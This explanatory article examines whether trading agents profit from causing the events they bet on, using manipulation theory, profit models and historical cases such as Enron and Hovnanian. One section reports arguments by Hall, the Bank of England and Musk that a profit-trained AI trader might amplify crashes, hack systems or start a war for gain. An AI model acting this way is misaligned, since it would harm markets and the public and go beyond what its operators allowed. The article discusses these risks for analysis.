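# Whether profit-maximizing trading agents gain incentives to influence events outside markets

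## What is the argument that a trader gains from causing the event it has bet on?

A trader holds shares, short sales, options and other positions whose value depends on future events. Most traders try to profit by forecasting those events, but a trader can also profit by causing an event it has bet on, tampering with the official record of it, or persuading other people that it has happened. Courts and legislatures have fought such conduct, known as market manipulation, for two centuries. Since the mid-2010s, a few technologists and financial regulators have argued that an AI system trained to maximize trading profit would have the same incentive, and might act on it without anyone intending it to.

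The argument starts from the fact that financial contracts pay according to what happens, mostly regardless of why it happened. Fire insurance pays nothing to an owner who set the fire, but a short sale has no such exclusion for a trader who caused the price to fall, although a court may take the profit away afterwards.

### Positions and what they pay

Five kinds of position cover most of the cases that matter here.

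| Position | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Long position | The trader buys an asset and gains if its price rises. | Buying a share at $50 and selling it at $60 brings $10. |
| Short sale | The trader borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number to give back to the lender. | Selling at $50 and buying back at $30 brings $20 a share, less the borrowing fee. |
| Put option | The trader pays for the right to sell an asset at a fixed price up to a set date. | A right to sell at $50 that costs $2 brings a profit of $18 if the share falls to $30, and loses the $2 if the share stays above $50. |
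| Credit default swap | The trader pays a regular premium, and the seller of the swap makes good the loss on a borrower's debt if the borrower defaults. | Cover on $10 million of bonds for $100,000 a year pays $6 million if the borrower defaults and the bonds drop to 40 cents on the dollar. |
| Event contract | The contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event occurs. | A $1 contract that costs 20 cents brings a profit of 80 cents if the event occurs and loses the 20 cents if it does not. |

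A trader can buy a credit default swap without owning the bonds, or an event contract on a hurricane without owning a house on the coast. Short sales, puts and swaps come up often in discussions of sabotage because, unlike a long position, they can make money when something goes wrong.

A trader who has bet on a bad event at a company gains if it happens, and often gains more if it happens soon. Allen, Litov and Mei (2004), in *Large Investors, Price Manipulation, and Limits to Arbitrage*, explain that a short seller must put up more collateral whenever the price rises, and that the lender can call the shares back at any time. A short seller can therefore judge a company correctly and still lose money because the bad news arrives too late. Buyers of put options and swaps face a similar problem, because the options expire and the swap premiums fall due.

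### Stake, outside route and incentive

Discussions of this subject often run together three things that can exist separately.

A trader's *stake* in an event is the value of its position if the event happens minus the value if it does not. Suppose a factory fire would cut a company's share price from $50 to $30. A trader who is short 100,000 shares has a stake of $2 million in the fire. A trader with expiring puts on the same number of shares, with the right to sell at $50, has the same stake and may have paid only $200,000 for it. Someone who owns 100,000 shares has an equal stake in there being no fire. The price paid for a position does not affect the stake, because that money is spent whether or not the event happens, so the holder of the 20-cent event contract has a stake of one dollar.

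An *outside route* is a way for the trader to change the event, its official record or people's beliefs about it, other than by placing orders. The owner of a hurricane contract has a stake but no way to affect the landfall itself. The night watchman at the factory has an outside route because he could leave a door unlocked, but he has no stake unless he trades.

A trader has an *incentive to influence* only when it has both a stake and an outside route, and the expected gain from using the route outweighs the downsides, including the risk of punishment. A fund manager who is short the company and knows a willing arsonist has both a stake and a route, but has no incentive in this sense if the likely prison sentence outweighs the $2 million. The term describes the trader's payoffs and doesn't imply malice or, in an AI system, wishes or feelings.

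The incentive can also be useful. Companies pay executives in shares so that the people with the most influence over the firm's fortunes gain by improving them. The incentive becomes harmful when managers profit from a fall in the share price, and American law addresses one such case directly. Allen and Gale (1992) note in *Stock Price Manipulation* that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made it illegal for managers to sell short the shares of their own firm. Managers can damage a company more easily than almost anyone else, but they need that power to do their jobs, so the law instead forbids the position that would reward its misuse.

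### Action, information and trade

Allen and Gale also introduced the classification that most later work on manipulation starts from. *Action-based manipulation* means profiting by changing the real value of an asset. The standard example is an owner who sells a company's shares short and then closes its factory. *Information-based manipulation* means profiting by spreading false or misleading claims about the asset. *Trade-based manipulation* means moving the price through buying and selling alone.

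Of the three, information-based manipulation has an especially long legal history. The encyclopedia entry *Market Manipulation* dates the first English decision to 1814, when the court in *Rex v De Berenger* condemned as a conspiracy to rig the market a scheme that spread false news of Napoleon's death to raise the price of British government securities. The internet has since made the method easier. *Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) mentions Jonathan Lebed, a New Jersey teenager who made $800,000 by manipulating share prices eleven times through posts on Yahoo Finance message boards.

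Trade-based manipulation is harder to explain because it seems like it should lose money. Heavy buying raises the price the trader pays, and selling then lowers the price the trader receives, so on average the manipulator buys high and sells low. Aggarwal and Wu call this the unraveling problem. Allen and Gale showed how manipulation can still be profitable. Other investors cannot tell whether a large buyer knows something good about the company or is bluffing. As long as they think the buyer may be informed, the price can stay high enough for a bluffer to sell at a profit.

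Market rules can also delay the unraveling. On August 2, 2004, Citigroup placed orders to sell 11 billion euros' worth of European government bonds within two minutes, on a trading system whose rules required dealers to keep quoting prices. The bank then bought back 4 billion euros' worth at lower prices. Aggarwal and Wu report that it made 15 million euros.

Action-based and information-based manipulation both work through channels outside the market. Trade-based manipulation stays within the order book, the running list of offers to buy and sell, and matters here mainly as a comparison. Some real schemes combine trading with outside methods. The people who manipulated the shares of China Venture Capital in 1999 and 2000 traded among their own accounts to drive up the price. They also issued false statements to the media after acquiring more than half the stock, which gave them enough votes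 to control the board. The share price rose from about 10 renminbi to 84, then fell to 15 when the scheme collapsed. The principal manipulator made at least 110 million renminbi.

It is uncertain how often any of this happens. Aggarwal and Wu collected 142 manipulation cases from US Securities and Exchange Commission releases between 1990 and 2001. The great majority were attempts to raise a price, which they link to restrictions on short selling. That is mildly reassuring about sabotage, which profits from lower prices. But the sample includes only people the regulator pursued, so it would miss any saboteur who escaped suspicion. The survey *Market manipulation* (2011) similarly reports that manipulation occurs in many kinds of market and that researchers know little about its frequency.

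### The argument about AI

Jonathan Hall has given the most careful public statement of the argument as it applies to AI systems. Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the stability of the whole UK financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech at the University of Exeter, Hall (2024) imagined two neural networks (programs that learn their behavior from data) that choose and carry out trades. "Val" estimates what assets are worth and trades when the market price differs. "Flo" studies the other traders to predict who will have to buy or sell, and trades before they do.

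Flo learns by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that makes profitable behavior more likely, in a market full of other agents who respond to its actions. A sudden shift in supply and demand hurts Val, whose estimates no longer fit. Hall supposes that Flo will discover it can make money from such shifts. If so, he asks, "why would it not act" to make them larger or more frequent? In the extreme case, Flo learns that an unstable market offers the largest profits and so has an incentive to amplify any outside shock, though nobody might notice this on an ordinary day.

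In his question, Hall goes from having a stake in instability to acting on that stake, without addressing the means or the cost. For Flo the gap is fairly small, because selling is already part of what it was built to do, and selling in large enough amounts can make a falling market fall further. Hall also points to simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which AI traders, with no instruction to collude, came close to the profits of a full cartel. Those results support the general idea that training on profit can produce harmful strategies nobody asked for. But they concern collusion through orders, and Hall offers no example of a network that learned to set off a crisis. He said explicitly that he was describing possible future systems, that he saw nothing like them in the 2024 market, and that the views were his own.

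Eleven months later the Committee as a whole repeated the worry. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that advanced trading models with more autonomy than those then in use "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and take steps to make such events more likely. This goes a little further than Hall's extreme case, in which the shock comes from elsewhere and Flo makes it worse. The Committee was clear that it was describing a possible future risk. In April 2025 trading firms were experimenting with networks that could run a strategy on their own, but such systems did not appear to be in widespread use. Firms that used neural networks mostly placed them inside rule-based systems with a person involved.

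Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had made a more dramatic version of the argument years before. In a clip from Werner Herzog's documentary *Lo and Behold*, published by Fortune (2016), he imagines a hedge fund that tells its AI only to maximize the value of its portfolio. The AI might decide that the best way was to "short consumer stocks, go long defense stocks, and start a war." In July 2017, he told a meeting of US state governors how the AI might start one. According to the transcript in The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology*, it would break into an airline's routing server, send a passenger jet over a war zone, and then give an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft was overhead. He had in mind the Malaysia Airlines flight shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, but he stressed that the story was hypothetical and that he did not believe it had happened.

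In Musk's speech, the AI chooses its positions and the war together, as parts of one plan. News reports made this less clear. GeekWire described an AI with a portfolio already heavy in defense stocks, and *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) described one that pumps up defense investments. The difference matters because a trader that first sees a way to influence an outside event, and is free to buy any position, can make its stake as large as the market allows, instead of having only the stake its existing portfolio gives it.

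Hall and Musk both assume that the machine pursues the goal its makers set rather than turning against them. Musk said the greatest risk was that an AI would follow "the will of people that establish its utility function", the formula that defines its goal. Hall argued similarly that trading firms reward return while the public needs a stable market, and that a system pursuing return may eventually sacrifice stability to it.

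The conclusions of Hall, the Committee and Musk differ more than they appear to. Hall and the Committee speak mainly of stress within markets, which orders can produce, and the trading network Hall describes outputs orders. Placing an order does not start a war, so for Musk's example to work, the system must also be able to do things such as send messages or break into computers. It must also have some way of connecting those acts to a share price that moves days or weeks later. Evidence that a network can learn to worsen a crash therefore does not show that it would learn to cause an event outside the market.

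The Committee's own document warns that AI-made disinformation could inflame geopolitical tensions, but only in its discussion of cyber threats, where it blames people with bad intentions. It never suggests that a trading model might produce the disinformation for profit.

An agent that can only place orders can still affect events outside the market, but only those that prices can cause. As the Bank of England notes, market instability can change the cost and availability of funding for the wider economy, so such an agent might push a weak company towards default.

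The argument also applies to human traders. Hall remarked that they already have, in principle, an incentive to amplify shocks, and that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority deals with it through its rules on market abuse. Human traders also have telephones and employees and can visit a factory, so they can already take the step that Musk's example must add for an AI.

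## When does changing the event pay better than just betting on it?

Betting alone makes money only if the trader knows something that the price doesn't reflect. Suppose a share price allows for a 30% chance that a company will win a large contract, and 30% is right. A buyer can expect to break even, before trading costs. A trader who can raise the chance to 50% doesn't need a better forecast, because the price becomes too low as soon as the trader decides to act. Whether to act depends on how much the act changes the odds, how much the event moves the price, how many shares the trader can buy before the price rises, and what the act costs.

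### The profit condition

If the event adds *D* dollars to the price of a share and the act raises the event's probability by *d*, each share the trader holds gains *Dd* on average, so *q* shares gain *qDd*.

The trader has to buy those shares first, and buying pushes the price up. In the simplest model of this *price impact*, every share bought raises the price by the same amount, *k*. The last of *q* shares costs *kq* more than the first and the average share costs *kq*/2 more, so the whole purchase costs an extra *kq*²/2. The act itself also costs *c*, which includes expected penalties (the chance of getting caught times the damage that would follow).

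Profit = *qDd* − *kq*²/2 − *c*

The next share brings in *Dd* and costs *kq* above the starting price, so the trader should keep buying until the two are equal, at *q* = *Dd*/*k*. Putting that back into the formula gives a profit of (*Dd*)²/2*k* − *c*. Acting therefore pays only if

(*Dd*)² > 2*kc*

For example, if *D* = $10, *d* = 0.2 and *k* = $2 per million shares, each share gains $2 on average and the best position is one million shares. The position gains $2 million and the price impact costs $1 million, so the trader profits from any act that costs less than $1 million. The trader stops buying when the price has risen by $2, the amount the act adds to the value of a share. The same formula covers a short sale if *D* is a fall in the price.

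The $1 million is only an average. If the share starts at $50 with a 30% chance of the event, it must be worth $47 without the event and $57 with it. The trader pays an average of $51 per share and, after acting, has an even chance of gaining $6 million or losing $4 million. A cautious trader would buy fewer shares than the formula gives.

The position and the act are worth little without each other:

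| | Trader does not act | Trader acts |
|---|---|---|
| No position | Nothing | Loses *c* |
| One million shares | Loses $1 million on average | Gains $1 million on average, minus *c* |

A trader who tried either step alone would lose money. Someone starting with no position has to plan both steps together, so the plan may come before the position, as in Elon Musk's story about the hedge fund and the war. But a trader who already holds 500,000 shares for some other reason gains $1 million from the act without buying more. If the trader also buys another million shares, the act is worth up to $2 million.

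Changing the event is also more attractive to a trader who forecasts better than the market. Suppose the market puts the chance at 30% and the trader correctly believes it is 50%. With the numbers above, betting alone earns $1 million. If the trader can also raise the chance to 70%, the best position doubles and the profit before the cost of the act is $4 million. The act adds $3 million for this trader, three times what it would add for one who knows no more than the market.

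### Liquidity and leverage

In a liquid market, large orders barely move the price, so *k* is small. Halving *k* doubles both the best position and the most the trader would pay for the act. *Market Sabotage is Rare*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, argues similarly that prediction markets should see far less sabotage than stock markets because they typically have far less money at stake, except where the event is much easier to influence than the value of a company.

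Aggarwal and Wu found that most of the prosecuted manipulation cases they studied came from small, illiquid markets with weak disclosure rules. This seems to point the other way, but most of those manipulators used methods such as rumors and wash sales (trades with oneself that create a false appearance of demand). They wanted to move the price before the company's real value changed, which is easier when a share is thinly traded. For a trader who changes the event itself, price impact only makes trading more expensive.

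The assumption that every share moves the price equally is also too simple. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, examined eight years of trading by every account in all liquid stocks on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They expected impact to grow linearly with order size for small orders, but for larger ones it grew roughly with the square root of size. By their average estimates, an order for 1% of a day's volume moves the price by about 8% of the stock's daily volatility, and an order four times as large moves it only twice as far.

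Replacing the straight-line model with a square-root one changes the amounts more than the reasoning. Suppose both give an impact of $2 at one million shares. For an act worth $2 a share, the best position is still one million shares, but the early shares cost more under the square-root model, so the act's total value is about $670,000 instead of $1 million. For an act worth $4 a share, the total value is $4 million under the straight-line model and about $5.3 million under the square-root model. Very disruptive acts therefore pay better than the simple condition suggests.

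Neither version accounts for how much money the trader has. One million shares at $51 cost $51 million. A trader with $5 million can buy about 100,000 of them, which makes the act worth only about $190,000. Borrowing lets the trader get closer to the full position, and so to the full $1 million. But if the event still doesn't happen, the trader loses $4 million of the $5 million. A call option (like a put, but a right to buy) gives similar leverage but limits the loss to what the option cost.

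### Cheap event contracts

An event contract can offer even more leverage. With $50,000, a trader can buy a million contracts at 5 cents each, if that many are for sale at that price, and receive $1 million if the event happens. Raising the event's probability from 5% to 25% then raises the expected payout by $200,000. At 75 cents each, the same money buys about 67,000 contracts, and raising the probability from 75% to 95% adds only about $13,000. A trader with little money and some control over events should therefore prefer contracts on unlikely events.

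Long shots are often overpriced, which reduces a manipulator's profit as well as an honest bettor's. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, cite an analysis of more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, an American prediction market, in which low-priced contracts won substantially less often than their prices implied. If a 5-cent contract really has a 3% chance, an act that adds 20 percentage points brings an expected profit of 18 cents per contract, instead of the 20 cents it would bring if the price were accurate.

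Macey and Enriques also argue that the danger grows as a contract becomes narrower. One person may be able to decide the next substitution or whether a chief executive says a particular word, but no single player can do much about a team's season record. In the profit condition, a narrow contract raises *d* and often lowers *c*, because a single ordinary-looking decision is easy to make and attracts little suspicion.

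### Opponents and observers

Every event contract has a buyer and a seller, so anyone who gains from the event faces someone who loses the same amount. A seller who can also influence the event outside the market has an incentive to prevent it. This incentive is weaker when the losses are spread across more sellers. If one person sold the million contracts in the example above, undoing the 20-point rise would be worth $200,000 to them. If a thousand people sold a thousand contracts each, it would be worth only $200 to each of them, and each might hope that somebody else would do it.

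Uncertainty about opponents can discourage people from manipulating an event. Macey and Enriques consider bets on who wins a baseball game much safer than bets on a single pitch, partly because a player who tries to lose on purpose cannot know whether someone on the other team is doing the same.

The same event may also bring the trader both a gain and a loss. A homeowner with fire insurance receives a payout after a fire but loses a house, so the net stake may be zero or negative. Britain's Life Assurance Act of 1774 applied this idea by voiding life insurance policies held by people with no interest in the insured person's survival. In the profit condition, *q* should therefore measure everything the trader would gain or lose from the event, including a job or reputation.

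Other traders may work out the plan from the orders. If they suspect it, they will raise their prices before the trader has finished buying. Such suspicion helps the bluffer in Allen and Gale's model, but it hurts a trader with a real plan. If suspicion doubles *k*, the act in the first example is worth $500,000 instead of $1 million. Someone who guesses the plan may also warn the people who could stop it.

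Prediction-market data contain signs of this defense. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) applies a standard measure of price impact, which corresponds to *k*, to 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. Trades by better-informed bettors moved prices more in markets about a single name than in broad-based markets. A market maker, who offers to buy and sell all day, has the same reason to fear a customer who will cause the outcome as one who already knows it.

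However, the gap between buying and selling prices was only modestly wider in the single-name markets. Bartlett and O'Hara explain that many bettors buy "yes" too eagerly in markets that mostly end in "no", and that market makers' profits from these bettors help cover their losses to informed traders. The eager bettors therefore make trading cheaper for anyone who plans to influence the event.

### Employees who bet on their own project

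The profit condition assumes that only one trader acts. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a company's internal market on whether a project will meet its deadline, where every trader is an employee who can help or hinder the project.

The employees begin with different opinions and some private information. One contract pays 1 if the project succeeds and another pays 1 if it fails, and their prices add to 1. Each employee chooses a position and how much effort to put into helping or hindering the project. Effort changes the *log-odds* of success, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. One unit of help raises a 50% chance to about 73%, but a 90% chance only to about 96%. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and hindering the project costs as much as helping it.

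Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that employees help the project exactly when their net bet is on its success, and hinder it exactly when their net bet is on failure. The size of each bet depends on how far the employee's initial opinion differs from the market's average and on how much the employee dislikes risk. Helping or hindering the project does not change these bets, because the price already reflects everyone's efforts.

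Much of the effort is wasted. For example, if two employees are equally cautious and the price is 50 cents, the optimist helps the project exactly as much as the pessimist hinders it. Despite the effort both put in, the project is as likely to succeed as if neither had done anything.

At other prices, the two employees' efforts do not cancel out. If the evidence is discouraging, both become more pessimistic, and the optimist's estimate ends up closer to 50% than the pessimist's. The optimist then expects the same effort to make a larger difference, so the optimist works harder and the project becomes more likely to succeed than the evidence suggested. This extra effort never raises the price above 50 cents. If the evidence is encouraging, the pessimist works harder and the project becomes less likely to succeed. In both cases, an executive who opens the market to learn about the project also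 changes its chance of success.

The log-odds assumption makes long shots less attractive than they looked earlier, because raising a probability from 5% to 25% takes more than twice as much effort as raising it from 40% to 60%. Only some real events behave like this. A player can easily make an unlikely pitch happen, for example.

The model leaves out several things that would matter in a real company:

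- **Price impact.** Employees behave as if their own orders did not move the price, so only their dislike of risk limits their bets.
- **Secrecy.** Everyone knows that everyone else can manipulate. Ottaviani and Sørensen contrast this with an earlier model by Jean-Luc Vila, in which traders cannot tell whether a manipulator is present.
- **Law and detection.** Nobody investigates, and sabotage carries no heavier penalty than extra work.
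- **Other stakes.** No employee has a bonus or a career that depends on the project.
- **Outsiders.** Every trader can affect the outcome, so nobody in the market is merely forecasting it.

### Two traders who decide the outcome together

Employees in that model trade against each other, so what one wins another loses. Traders who share control of an outcome can also cooperate if their profits come from someone else. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies this with two players, Alice and Bob, who trade in turn and then each cast a vote of 0 or 1. The contract pays the average of the two votes. A vote can stand for any contribution to the outcome, such as whether an engineer delivers a component on time.

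Each player starts with a private signal, also 0 or 1, and an honest player votes according to it. Alice trades first, from a starting price of 0.50. Alice knows how likely Bob is to trade. If he doesn't, he votes honestly.

Every trade is with an automated market maker, which rewards traders for moving the price towards the final outcome. Under one common rule, a trader earns the squared error of the price before the trade minus the squared error after it. Voting dishonestly costs nothing, so *c* is zero, and once Alice has pushed the price up, she always earns more by voting 1.

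Suppose Alice has pushed the price up to *p*. Bob can vote 1 as well, which makes the outcome 1, and then move the price to 1 and earn (1 − *p*)². Or he can vote 0, which makes the outcome 0.50, and then move the price back to 0.50 and earn (*p* − 0.50)². Voting 1 earns him more only if *p* is below 0.75. Alice therefore stops at 0.75, which leaves Bob just enough profit to go along with her. She earns 0.1875 and he earns 0.0625, so she takes three-quarters of the money. Chakraborty and Das's *Trading On A Rigged Game*, a fuller version of the work, puts her share at about 68% or 78% under two other common rules.

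This collusion occurs when Bob is likely enough to trade. It is one of the game's two kinds of equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the other, Bob will probably stay out of the market and vote honestly, so Alice predicts his vote and moves the price to her honest estimate of the outcome, though her own vote may still be dishonest.

Alice can prefer collusion even when Bob is unlikely to trade. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's signal is 1. She then prefers collusion unless Bob has more than a 95.37% chance of staying out, so a chance of about 5% that he trades is enough. If Bob were certain to stay out, her best price would be 0.875, which would earn her about 0.141 on average. A price of 0.75 would still earn her 0.125, so she gives up only about 0.016 to protect herself against betrayal. If she chose 0.875 and Bob did trade, he would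 betray her and she would lose about 0.141, whereas at 0.75 she would earn 0.1875 if he traded.

The two equilibria also differ in what an observer can learn from prices. When Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice's price is her honest forecast, and an observer can work out her signal from it as long as that signal tells her something about Bob's. When he is likely to trade, her price is one of two fixed numbers, 0.25 or 0.75 under the squared-error rule, and an observer can learn only which way she expected his signal to point. In both cases, a market can have a perfect forecasting record because its traders are choosing the results. If Bob trades, the final price matches the outcome exactly, because he knows how both of them will vote.

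Chakraborty and Das leave out law, detection and any downside to voting dishonestly. Their main model also has no outsiders, although they sketch what happens when some are added. Honest voters who never trade reduce Alice and Bob's control, but two kinds of equilibrium remain. Traders with no vote who trade before Alice only change her starting price, and those who trade after Bob have no effect. Outsiders who trade between the two could disrupt the arrangement by taking Bob's share of the profit, but Chakraborty and Das leave that case open.

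Whoever funds the market maker pays for the collusion, so no trader on the other side has a reason to stop it. In many real markets, other customers would pay instead, as in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), where uninformed bettors bear the loss.

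## What have human traders done to make their bets come true?

### Official power

In April 1863, the New York City Council let the Harlem Railroad build a streetcar line the length of Broadway, and the railroad's shares rose from $50 to $75. Members of the council then sold the shares short, together with Daniel Drew, one of the railroad's directors. They planned to repeal the permission and buy the shares back after the price fell.

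The council did repeal it, but the plan failed. Cornelius Vanderbilt, who owned much of the railroad's stock and helped run it, found out and secretly bought up all the stock. The short sellers needed shares to return, and only Vanderbilt had any to sell. In the account that Allen and colleagues quote from Allen and Gale, he made the councilmen settle at $179 a share. Anyone who had sold at $75 lost $104 a share, more than they would have gained if the railroad had become worthless.

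Vanderbilt's method is called a *corner*. One buyer gains control of nearly all the available shares and can then set the price short sellers must pay to close their positions. He used it again in 1864, when he sought a bill from the state legislature for the same streetcar line. Drew and a group of legislators spread news that the bill would pass, sold shares short at the higher price, and then defeated the bill. The shares fell from $150 to $100 in two days. But Vanderbilt and his allies kept buying until they owned 137,000 shares of a company that had issued only 110,000. Short sellers had sold them the other 27,000 and had no way to deliver them. They settled at $285 a share, and Drew lost more than half a million dollars.

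The politicians completely controlled the event in both years and still lost money. In terms of the profit condition, they had raised the event's probability to nearly 100% but misjudged how the event would affect the price.

In 1869, the financier Jay Gould tried to corner the gold market and sway the officials who controlled the government's gold. About $20 million of gold was in circulation, and the government held another $75 million that it could sell at any time. Gould recruited Abel Corbin, President Grant's brother-in-law, and lobbied Grant and other officials on the benefits of a high gold price while building a $50 million position. When officials became suspicious, Gould secretly sold while urging his friends to keep buying. Their buying pushed the price from $140 to $160, but government sales brought it back to $140 the same day. Allen and colleagues report that the swing ruined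 hundreds of Wall Street firms.

### Companies and banks

The standard example of action-based manipulation resembles a real case at the American Steel and Wire Company. According to Allen and Gale, its managers sold the company's stock short and then closed its mills. The share price fell from about $60 to about $40, and the managers bought back their shares and reopened the mills.

Newspaper reports from the time are less conclusive. National Watchman's *The Wire Trust* reported that the company had closed twelve mills, put about 10,000 people out of work and cut its wire and nail prices by about a quarter. It also reported that John Gates, the company's head, had sold short with his friends and made several million dollars, but it gave no trading records.

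The company said it closed the mills because it had more wire than it could sell. The Morning Oregonian (1900) reprinted a review from the trade journal *Iron Age*, in which other branches of the industry denied that iron and steel prices were in danger of collapse. Large buyers in the West had just placed heavy orders. But some manufacturers had been quietly cutting the price of steel bars for some time, so the glut may have been partly real. A manager with too much wire might close mills without having bet on the share price. The short sales would make the closure manipulation, but the evidence for them is weaker than for any other part of the story.

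Unlike the New York councilmen, who could not increase the supply of Harlem shares, a company's directors can rescue a short position by creating new shares. In March 1868, Vanderbilt tried to take over the Erie Railroad while Drew and Gould sold its shares to him. He seemed to have them cornered. But Drew, an Erie director, converted a large hidden issue of bonds into stock and flooded the market with it. Vanderbilt had spent $7 million on Erie shares by the time his corner broke.

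Later that year, Drew and Gould sold Erie and other stocks short, then withdrew large sums from New York banks. They hoped to force up interest rates and bring down the whole market, which was easier then because the United States had no central bank to lend to banks that ran short. Gould then changed sides without telling Drew and bought all the available Erie stock. The price jumped from $35 to $55 while Drew was still short 70,000 shares. When they tried the same scheme in 1872, Drew betrayed Gould, who escaped because he had the shares to deliver. Their collusion was never stable, unlike that of Alice and Bob in Chakraborty and Das's model.

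### Power plants

Electricity is hard to store, and most customers do not use less of it when the wholesale price jumps. Closing a few plants on a day of high demand can therefore make the price several times higher, which benefits anyone who has already bought power for later delivery.

In 2004, federal prosecutors charged Reliant Energy Services, a power trader whose parent group owned plants in California, with deliberately driving up electricity prices. They said Reliant had bought power in advance and faced a loss of millions of dollars when prices fell in June 2000, so it shut down most of the group's California plants for about two days. Reliant maintained that it had broken no rule in force at the time. It paid $13.8 million to settle with the federal energy regulator in 2003 and a $22.2 million penalty to resolve the criminal case in 2007.

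Recordings of traders at the energy company Enron provide more direct evidence. A public utility in Washington State obtained them and released them in 2005. In one, from January 2001, a trader asks an operator at a Las Vegas power plant to come up with a reason to shut down. The plant went offline the next day, while California was having rolling blackouts. Three Enron traders pleaded guilty to fraud in the western power markets, though their cases were mainly about false information given to California's grid operator.

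### Credit default swaps

A lender normally wants its borrower to survive, but credit default swaps can reverse this. Suppose a lender owns $10 million of a struggling company's bonds, which would be worth 40 cents on the dollar in bankruptcy. The company offers to replace them with new bonds worth 70 cents. An uninsured lender should accept, because $7 million is better than $4 million. A lender with swaps covering the full $10 million would receive $4 million from the bonds and $6 million from the swaps in a bankruptcy. It should refuse the offer, as long as the exchange would not trigger the swaps. With swaps covering $20 million, it would receive a total of $16 million in a bankruptcy.

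The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black called such a lender an *empty creditor* because it keeps its vote over the company's debt but no longer bears the loss if the company fails. In *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem* (2011), the economists Patrick Bolton and Martin Oehmke showed that insuring lenders has benefits as well as costs. In their model, some borrowers could repay but threaten to default to get better terms. An insured lender is harder to threaten, so borrowers repay more often and can borrow more. But lenders buy more insurance than is best for them and their borrowers together, and some companies that could have been saved go bankrupt. This happens even when the swap sellers foresee the problem and charge a fair price.

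The model's lenders only refuse to help a company that is already in trouble, but some real swap holders have caused defaults themselves. *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates, describes investors who did this by using their voting power in securitizations (bundles of loans resold to investors). They profited when their swaps gained more than their other holdings lost. Manipulation was generally difficult to prove.

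**Hovnanian and GSO.** In 2017, the American homebuilder Hovnanian could afford its interest payments but needed to refinance some of its bonds. GSO Capital Partners, part of the investment firm Blackstone, offered it cheap financing on the condition that it miss a payment on purpose. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2018) sets out the plan:

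1. GSO bought a large position in swaps on Hovnanian's debt.
2. A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of Hovnanian's own bonds.
3. Hovnanian would skip the $1.04 million in interest that it owed the subsidiary on May 1, 2018. Under the standard swap contract, a missed payment of $1 million or more counts as a default.
4. Hovnanian would also issue long-term bonds with a low interest rate, designed to trade well below their face value. The payout on a swap depends on the price of the company's cheapest bond, so these bonds would make the swaps pay more.

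Other bondholders would still receive their interest, and the missed payment was too small to put the rest of Hovnanian's debt into default. *Unconventional CDS Credit Events*, a briefing from another law firm, Kramer Levin, explains that GSO would pass some of its swap profit on to Hovnanian through the cheap financing. The swap sellers would pay for both GSO's profit and Hovnanian's savings.

One of them was the hedge fund Solus, which had sold $260.5 million of protection. Every 10 cents off the price of the cheapest bond would cost it another $26 million. Solus offered Hovnanian a cheap loan of its own with the opposite condition, that Hovnanian would be in default on the loan if it ever missed a payment that triggered the swaps. The price of protection now reflected which lender traders expected to win. Bloomberg's *GSO Beats Rival Funds to Hovnanian Deal in Credit Swaps Showdown* noted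 that this price shot up while the company's shares and bonds showed few signs of panic.

After GSO won, Solus Alternative Asset Management sued to stop what its *Complaint* (2018) called "an imminent fraud". The defense was that the deal was a real refinancing. Hovnanian had struggled to find lenders and judged GSO's terms best for its shareholders. It was not a party to any swap, so it had no contract with Solus to break. The trade publication IFR's *Investors cry foul over Blackstone's CDS fraud* conceded that the move might not be illegal. It also said that GSO had done something similar at Codere and Norske Skog, though both companies were in some distress.

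The judge accepted expert testimony that traders price swaps on the assumption that companies try to avoid default. But she refused to block the deal in January 2018, because money could compensate Solus later and the swap industry could rewrite its contracts. She did not decide whether the plan was manipulation. In April, the US derivatives regulator said that intentional defaults might be manipulation (Scigliuzzo, 2018, *CFTC steps into debate on voluntary defaults*).

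Hovnanian skipped the payment on May 1 but paid at the end of the month, before the grace period ran out, so the swaps never paid out. Solus dropped its lawsuit. Bloomberg (2018) noted that the settlement left the wider question open. In 2019, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, the industry's trade body, published new contract terms under which a missed payment counts as a default only if it is linked to a decline in the borrower's financial health.

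Sellers of credit default swaps can also make their bets come true through a refinancing that moves a company's debt to a different legal entity. This can leave the swaps with nothing to insure, so the sellers keep collecting premiums at almost no risk. *Opportunistic Credit Default Swap Strategies* (Carruzzo, Zide and King, 2018) discusses these "orphan" swaps alongside intentional defaults.

In 2015, the telephone company Windstream moved much of its network into a separate company and leased it back. Two years later, the hedge fund Aurelius, which held more than a quarter of one series of Windstream's bonds, declared that the deal had violated the bond contract. Windstream had not missed a payment, and most bondholders had shown no interest in the issue. Many traders believed that Aurelius also held swaps that would pay out if Windstream defaulted.

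Aurelius argued that it was enforcing the bond contract as written, and in February 2019 a federal judge in New York agreed. He awarded the fund about $310 million, and Windstream filed for bankruptcy ten days later. The ruling depended on the wording of the contract, so it did not settle whether Aurelius had acted to profit from a swap position. Windstream had in fact breached the contract. If Aurelius did stand to gain from a default, that gave it a reason to enforce a promise that other bondholders were willing to overlook.

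### Patent challenges

American law allows almost anyone to petition the Patent Office to cancel a patent that it should not have granted. In 2015, the hedge fund manager Kyle Bass helped set up the Coalition for Affordable Drugs, which filed more than thirty such petitions against drug patents. His strategy included selling the drug companies' shares short.

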